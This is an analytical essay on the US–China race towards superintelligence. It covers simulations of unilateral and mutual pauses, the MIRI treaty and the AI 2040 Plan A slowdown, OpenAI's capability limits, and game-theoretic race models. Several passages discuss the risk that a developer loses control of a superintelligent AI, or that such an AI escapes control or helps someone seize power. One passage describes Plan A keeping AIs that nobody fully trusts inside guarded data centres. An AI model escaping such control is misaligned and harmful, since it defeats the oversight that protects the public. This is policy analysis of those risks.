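If the follower had kept its original speed of 4.9 units a month, it would have caught up in six months. Instead it takes twelve, closing more than two thirds of the gap in the first six. This is awkward for anyone who wants to negotiate during a pause, because the leader loses most of its advantage in the first half of that time.

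In the full version of the model, research also accelerates, because compute doubles every six months and better AI models help build their successors. In this version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took both it and the lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests measuring it, because if Chinese progress mostly depends on American models, slowing America alone would slow both countries without a treaty. But the essay describes itself as speculative, and its evidence is a few social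 media posts and one researcher's rough guess. It also notes that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use.

The compute figures suggest that 12 months is too long. In the calibrated model, the follower's own research is equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute, but China has roughly 11% to 14% of America's. Gan also reports versions with a stronger follower that still starts six months behind. It catches up in 9.1 months with the equivalent of about 7% of the leader's compute, and in 7.6 months with about 18%. China's share falls between these two, which points to a little over eight months. That estimate assumes Chinese chips and researchers are as productive as American ones, which favours China, so the true figure could be somewhat longer. If the lead is three months instead of six, the catch-up time shrinks roughly in proportion.

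The calculation assumes that diffusion is gradual and slows as the gap closes, so it would not hold if a spy copied the leader's best AI model and closed the gap in a day.

### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead for much longer than one that stops, provided it goes fast enough. If the leader advances at speed *v* and the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, the gap *G* changes by *v* − *a* − *δG* each month, where *δG* is the follower's gain from copying. The gap settles towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, which is positive if *v* is greater than *a*. A leader at least as fast as the follower's own research keeps its lead, because copying can't take the follower past it. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

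In the example above, the threshold is one unit a month, about a fifth of full speed. A leader that went at half speed would stay ahead permanently, but its lead would shrink. If it later had to halt, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. So a slowdown shortens the pause the leader can take later without being overtaken, even if the slowdown alone would never let the follower catch up.

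The threshold looks very low in the full model. Leaders normally spend half their compute on capability research, but could cut this to about 0.86% of their compute without losing the lead. At 0.5%, with a quarter of compute going to safety, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. Again, these figures are low because the follower's own research is weak. If the follower has a ninth to a seventh of the leader's compute and uses it equally well, the same formula gives a minimum of about 6% to 7%.

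### How much risk a pause removes

Slowing down is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer. Gan's model therefore includes a monthly chance of catastrophe, which comes partly from using powerful AI models and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger of any later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been. The simulation starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed.

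The simulation's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the six-month lead and the year of catch-up all come from the August article by Lifland and colleagues, who had spent "the better part of a week" on their ideas. The 75% chance that the leader's own development, at full speed, ends in catastrophe comes from the same article. The simulation therefore doesn't independently support the group's proposals, but it is useful for working out what would follow if the group's guesses were roughly right.

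In a race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader and only 13 from the follower. This is why a 12-month mutual pause, with a 27% risk, is hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a 29% risk. But the leader uses up its whole lead after pausing alone for 12 months, while a mutual pause can go on for longer. Extending it to 24 months would reduce the risk to 7%, if both sides kept to it.

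The table shows the results of some of the leader's options while the follower races. The first column of figures assumes that the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the final stage. The second assumes that the other country carries on until it gets there too.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
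| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Full speed with 25% of compute on safety | 57% | 99% |
| Using only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety research done during it. If companies stop all research and just serve customers, the risk falls only from 80% to 71%, and the leader loses its lead. This counts against the simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues proposed, in which the government makes companies spend all their compute on customers. They described it as a stopgap, and on these numbers it should be short. Moving compute from customers to safety without slowing down at all reduces the risk further, to 57%.

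The last two policies in the table, the risk ceiling and the rule about older models, raise the global risk above that of a race. Both reduce the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI, from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the rule about older models. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up at a very high level of capability, having done safety research at only half the leader's rate. That makes two dangerous programmes instead of one, and under the ceiling the follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 points to 47.

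Researchers disagree about how to use a lead. In August, Lifland and colleagues wanted most of the delay to come late, when AI would be capable enough to help with safety research and mistakes would be most dangerous. They considered risk limits the best policy if a government could run them well. Gan's result suggests that this is good advice only for a country without a rival close behind. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute for now, which spread the delay more evenly. The rule about older models also closely resembles Amodei's waiting period, though a lag of 60 to 90 days may be too short to have the same effect.

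The best time for a pause depends on how fast AI advances. The leader does best to pause immediately if progress takes 18 months from start to finish, but to wait almost 15 months if the same progress takes 36. Even then, the pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race.

A country can also try to lengthen the pause its lead allows. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, which better security might do, extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. A leader that used the extra time for a longer pause would cut the risk from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would cut the risk only to 24%. Anthropic is more optimistic about policy, and thinks that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

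### If the winner's arrival doesn't end the danger

The encouraging figures all assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final stage. Gan suggests that the winner might, for example, intervene defensively so that the other country's AI is no longer a threat. He calls this a substantive assumption. Without it, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%, because after both countries resume and the leader finishes, the follower still goes through the most dangerous stage with much less safety research behind it.

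In this case, a unilateral pause only reduces the risk from 99% in a race to 94%. The argument for pausing alone therefore depends on the leader being able to neutralise its rival's AI at the end. That ability is close to the decisive advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt a small lead can give. Someone who shares their doubts has less reason to fear losing the race, but also less reason to expect a pause by the winner to keep everyone safe.

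But the leader might not have to defeat the follower if the follower becomes more careful. If the follower's safety research went as fast as the leader's normally does, the risk after a unilateral pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept to its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A country that pauses therefore has a good reason to share what it learns about safety, even with its rival. Some safety research reveals how the best models work, though, which would help the follower catch up.

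## The case for a joint halt or joint slowdown

The AI Futures Project wants even a unilateral pause to end in talks with China, because the American lead would run out. Supporters of joint restraint think rivals should restrain AI development together from the start, or as soon afterwards as they can. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. They think a halt by the United States and China alone would have the same weakness, though the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up.

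If advanced AI brings military power, it isn't obvious why a rival would agree to hold back. Supporters answer that a rival who thought it through would want an agreement out of self-interest.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a race to build superintelligence would endanger the country running it if two assumptions are true. People who want the United States to race usually make both assumptions, and the paper accepts them for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care above all about survival.

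The first danger is war. An AI that could defeat any military could presumably also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that expected this might attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Better security gives the rival more reason to attack, because it can no longer keep pace through espionage. The rival might not attack if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

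The developer could also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. An AI stronger than every military would threaten its owner too. It would have to improve very quickly, because slow gains would spread to other countries, and quick improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it.

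Even if the developer kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could then end democracy in their own country, even if it had joined the race to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits this definition, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* for racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think verification that is far from perfect could still make an agreement work.

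The result depends heavily on the payoffs, though, and another of their examples gives the opposite one. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

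The quality of verification needed therefore depends mostly on how dangerous leaders think *winning* would be. The argument also does not support stopping alone, because restraint helps only if the rival holds back too.

### What leaders would have to believe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, a state that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. North Korea, for example, broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because it knows nobody would win a nuclear war.

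On this account, people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The page concedes that some country might take that gamble, but argues that the odds are nothing like that. If a leader remained unconvinced, the convinced powers would warn that they considered any attempt a threat to their lives, and would use force as a last resort. Katzke and Futerman expect less need for force, since the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter informed rivals.

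A state sure that advanced AI would destroy it would presumably hold back, but it is difficult to convince leaders of this when experts are unsure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance should be enough to justify a halt. That may make a halt wise for humanity, but a government that reasoned as in the example above would still want to be more than 90% sure that its rival would halt too, unless it also feared war or a coup at home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

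### A halt and a slowdown compared

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a proposed agreement in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would slow it down. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, summarises the deal's terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

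| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China lead a council that can add members, and aim for every country to join | The United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain |
| Forbidden | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, research that leads towards superintelligence, and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 top chips | AI above a ceiling that both countries raise together, secret AI research, and AI chips outside inspected data centres |
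| Still allowed | Existing models, smaller training runs, and specialised AI such as self-driving cars | Training and selling better models up to the ceiling, and building more data centres |
| Duration | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Rewards for joining | Security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Data centres, access to the best permitted models, and a share of the wealth they create |
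| Penalties for staying out | Chip export controls, sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project | No new AI chips, because factories supply only licensed customers |
| If the deal collapses | Chips survive, so a country could restart quickly unless others stopped it | The rivals destroy the data centres built under the deal and fall back on smaller reserves |

MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, so companies could keep using it but could not train another model on that scale. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while smaller runs would need no permission.

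The ban on research is the more controversial part. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on compute would not last without them. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, an amount nobody would be monitoring. One big discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer cut the requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

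Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models. Outsiders could then check for unsafe practices, and companies would have less reason to race because competitors could copy any improvement. But secret projects could copy it too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress if research were fully open, compared with 7% if governments kept the algorithms secret.

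A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that open research would lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspectors of large data centres would miss. A co-author replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

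The two proposals also differ on whether time alone makes the world safer. Alexander expects a deal that only freezes AI progress to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A participant could also cheat by hiding chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A therefore lets AI advance to the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and then pauses development. The AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, even if nobody fully trusted them.

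Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because AIs weak enough to be safe might not solve the problem and stronger ones might not be trustworthy. The choice between the two proposals depends on whether this gamble is worse than the risk of trying to hold a treaty together for decades. Neither risk looks small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview that the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even under Plan A (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

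### Putting computers where a rival can disable them

Plan A would greatly increase the world's compute so that companies could use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. If the deal collapsed, the countries would resume the race with these extra chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

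The plan's solution is to build America's new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China's in Canada, next to the United States. The owners could not defend them. If the deal broke down, the owners would destroy the computers as they left so that the neighbour couldn't seize them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips at home. In Plan A's figures, these reserves preserve the balance from before the deal, with 80% of the compute in the United States, 8% in China and 12% elsewhere.

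Plan A calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*, by analogy with mutually assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Forethought argues that the analogy counts against the idea. Fear of retaliation stops countries from firing nuclear weapons, and under Plan A it would also discourage them from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy the punishing country's data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but the destruction would leave it with a tenth as much. To stop a cheat from rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robotic industry.

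*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, adds that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI could also start the destruction just to weaken its rival.

The threat is probably most believable in the first years, when there is less to destroy. It becomes less so as the data centres become more valuable, which is also when a breakdown would be most dangerous. Forethought suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. That would leave less spare compute for a sudden race, and governments could still add chips later. But software leaks more easily than hardware, and the larger models that Plan A favours may be easier to monitor. Forethought leans towards starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

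### Limits agreed between companies

Leaders at OpenAI have proposed something much milder. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November 2026, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal would require laboratories to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

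The limits in the OpenAI proposal would rise as safeguards improved, so it is not a ban. Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". MIRI's agreement would keep superintelligence off limits until strict conditions were met, possibly for decades. The OpenAI proposal is closer to Plan A's rising limits, but it starts with an agreement between companies rather than a treaty between states.

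An agreement between companies could take effect sooner than a treaty, but it would bind only the companies that joined, and the others could free-ride. Perplexity may also be too narrow a measure. Companies can make a model more capable after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks, and much of that improvement may not show up in its perplexity. A company could then stay within the perplexity limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

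### Would states sign, and would they stay?

Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they don't give the country a reason to keep it. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman also points out that an American president could not put the plan into effect by order alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims.

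Katzke and Futerman agree that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology, but they reply that rivals in a trust dilemma already want joint restraint and only need reassurance that the other side isn't cheating. This works as long as both governments keep believing that a race would be disastrous. A new president who thought superintelligence was controllable might want to leave the agreement, however good the inspections were. One estimate from Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously decays in its first ten years at about 50%.

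China may not want to join. Plan A predicts that China would welcome a deal because it is losing the race and a deal would enforce a tie. The critical review doubts that Beijing sees itself as losing, because China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and may not think an eight-month gap in AI is fatal. A Plan A co-author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would become keener on a deal. That is plausible, but it means the two countries might never want a deal at the same time. The United States could also object that Plan A gives away the American lead. Forethought worries that China would emerge from a failed deal with up-to-date algorithms and, unless the two sides really destroyed the data centres, far more chips.

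The review also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. American regulators consider it dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. The author replied that even this would be better than no agreement, and that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure. This is a reasonable defence of the deal but doesn't answer the criticism that governments might refuse to sign without knowing how they would settle disputes.

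Another reason for doubt is that great powers have rarely given up a potent military technology without a substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it still had nuclear weapons. Later treaties limited the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals without abolishing them.

Supporters can reply that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon it relies on. Kokotajlo adds that superintelligence would be much more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. It might escape control or help somebody seize power at home, whereas nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator.

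Countries would also keep a partial substitute for the AI they gave up. Under MIRI's agreement they could still use today's AI, and under Plan A they could eventually use AI as good as the best human experts. The reply is stronger for Plan A, because a general who wants better AI than today's would get some of it. But the reply will weaken as frontier models become more useful in war, since giving up the next model will then feel more like giving up a weapon.

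### What inspectors would see

Governments may also refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and when the technology is used widely throughout a country.

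AI in general is poorly suited to a treaty, and Katzke and Futerman think an agreement covering all of it would probably fail. They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because it would need huge, recognisable data centres and no economy depends on it yet. A country could protect most of its military secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run AI for its armed forces.

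That would help with an agreement that covered only the largest projects. MIRI's agreement would cover much more, because even a cluster of 17 top chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many military and business computers unrelated to superintelligence. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leak sensitive information and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections.

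Plan A would reduce secrecy by publishing AI research, but the review warns that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read nearly everything people and companies ask AI to do. A co-author of the plan replied that much more of this use could stay private and the plan would still work. Both proposals would still require rivals to be more open than they have so far been willing to discuss.

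### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Neither government announced any limit on superintelligence.

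Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave American regulation of advanced AI unchanged. The official reactions to Amodei's proposal in December did not bring a joint pause any closer.

An incident channel could still be useful because it might keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it could also help build trust. In 2024, the two countries agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* attributes that statement to careful, often halting talks, which people outside government kept going when there were no formal ones. But that promise didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to do, while a halt would require both to give up a great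 deal.

Kokotajlo no longer thinks the United States should wait for a deal. He told Rodriguez that the US should regulate its own companies first, which he expects to slow China as well, and then invite China to match the rules.

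## Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in a stag hunt, while Aschenbrenner's warning that either side would break out of an agreement sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters to a country thinking of stopping alone, because its rival will race regardless in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt would rather stop too once it is sure the ban is real.

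Several researchers have modelled the race as a game in which each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how valuable winning is and how dangerous it is to rush.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models build on it.

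Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but only the winner's affect the chance of disaster.

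A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to another team, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

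*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or greater hostility between them, and rises when skill matters more than risk-taking (a large *μ*). With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

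| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety level to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a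 safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity halves, it can raise that level to 0.6. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by the amount of their lead follows the same logic, except that in this model the same lead allows more safety when the rivals hate each other less.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer if all teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. In general, though, more competitors mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more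 competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

Armstrong and his colleagues don't let a team drop out, but their payoffs imply that a team can do better by quitting than by racing. Take two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5. If both race, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.375. If one quits, the other can take full precautions without risking defeat, so the quitter gets 0.5 for certain.

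This is close to the most favourable case for a unilateral ban that a model of this kind can produce. It requires the remaining team to know that its AI is dangerous, know how to make it safe, and have no third competitor close behind. With full enmity, the quitter would get nothing, so it would stay in. American politicians who talk about Chinese AI usually sound closer to full enmity than to half enmity.

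### When haste pays

A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, simplifies the choice further. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The report's model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust.

Two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*, which is below 50%. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c* from the added risk of catastrophe.

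When both are cautious, each can expect (*A* + *B*)/2. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore tempting if

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

Moving *c* to the right and everything else to the left gives

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much more it gets for being first than second. If this product is greater than the harm from haste, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the product is smaller, Abraham and her colleagues call the result a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

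Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, so the left-hand side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows what one country can expect when the cost is below and above this threshold.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, *c* = 1 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Accelerates, *c* = 1 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Cautious, *c* = 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Accelerates, *c* = 3 | 5.4 | 3 |

At *c* = 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. At *c* = 3, a country does best to copy its rival.

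Passing the threshold doesn't make restraint likely, however. Accelerating improves a country's prospects by 2.4 whether or not the rival accelerates. It also adds a loss of *c*, but only if the rival would have been cautious, since a rival that accelerates causes that loss to both countries anyway. If the rival is cautious with probability *p*, caution is therefore better only when *pc* is greater than 2.4. A country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will be cautious if *c* = 3, but just over 20% sure if *c* = 12.

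Governments might also be able to lower the threshold. If the country that comes second gets 6 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the technology, the threshold halves to 1.2. If instead haste helps less, so that the cautious country still wins 40% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.8, and even *c* = 1 is enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

None of this helps a country that wants to stop alone. Against a rival that accelerates, a cautious country does 2.4 worse than it would by racing, however large *c* is, because one hasty programme already does all the damage. Abraham and her colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty programmes were more dangerous than one. In this example, a country would hold back even against a racing rival if its own haste added more than 2.4 to the damage it suffered. That seems quite possible for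 a leader, since most of the danger in Gan's simulation of a race comes from the leader.

Other economists assume the dilemma more directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always becomes less secure by this measure, because the formula has no term for losing control of AI. The paper leaves this risk out because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one. Some governments may well think like this, but then they race because they discount the danger of misalignment, and they might stop if they came to see it as close.

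*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June, presents another model, which adds the option of sabotage. In its starting version, a single round between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, or the chance to strike first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, and the cooperation is then about preventing the spread of AGI. So Root and Abraham's team agree on the main point, that restraint makes sense only if countries take a shared danger into account. Root's model also suggests that a country that stops its own programme could stay in the contest by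 trying to disrupt its rival's.

### How likely a loss of control has to be

RAND's cost *c* combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the two, which makes it easier to compare the model with what people say about the risk.

If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so a joint pause is worth 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains *W*. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, everyone loses *D*. A side that builds alone is certain to win the race, so it can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Building alone beats a joint pause only if this is above zero, which means that

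*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, and quotes his argument at length. Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. But 50% is the threshold only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. Most people would presumably think human extinction is much worse than winning is good, which would make the threshold lower.

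The essay then notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and concludes that by their own estimates cooperation with China should be possible. This is true but a little too encouraging, because an agreement only becomes possible at the threshold, and close to it each side would need almost complete trust.

To see how much trust, suppose the losing side loses as much as the winner gains, as the essay assumes. Racing against a rival that also races is then better than pausing by (1 − *q*)*W*, since it gives a country an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. Weighing this against the loss from racing when the rival has paused, a country should pause only if the probability that its rival will pause is above

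(1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*)

If *D* is nine times *W*, the required probability is 100% when *q*, the chance of losing control, is 10%. It drops to 90% when *q* is 11%, 63% when it is 15% and 44% when it is 20%. If *D* is 99 times *W*, a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control needs to be only about 9% sure of its rival. Two governments that accept the same 10% estimate could behave differently, depending on how much worse than defeat they consider extinction.

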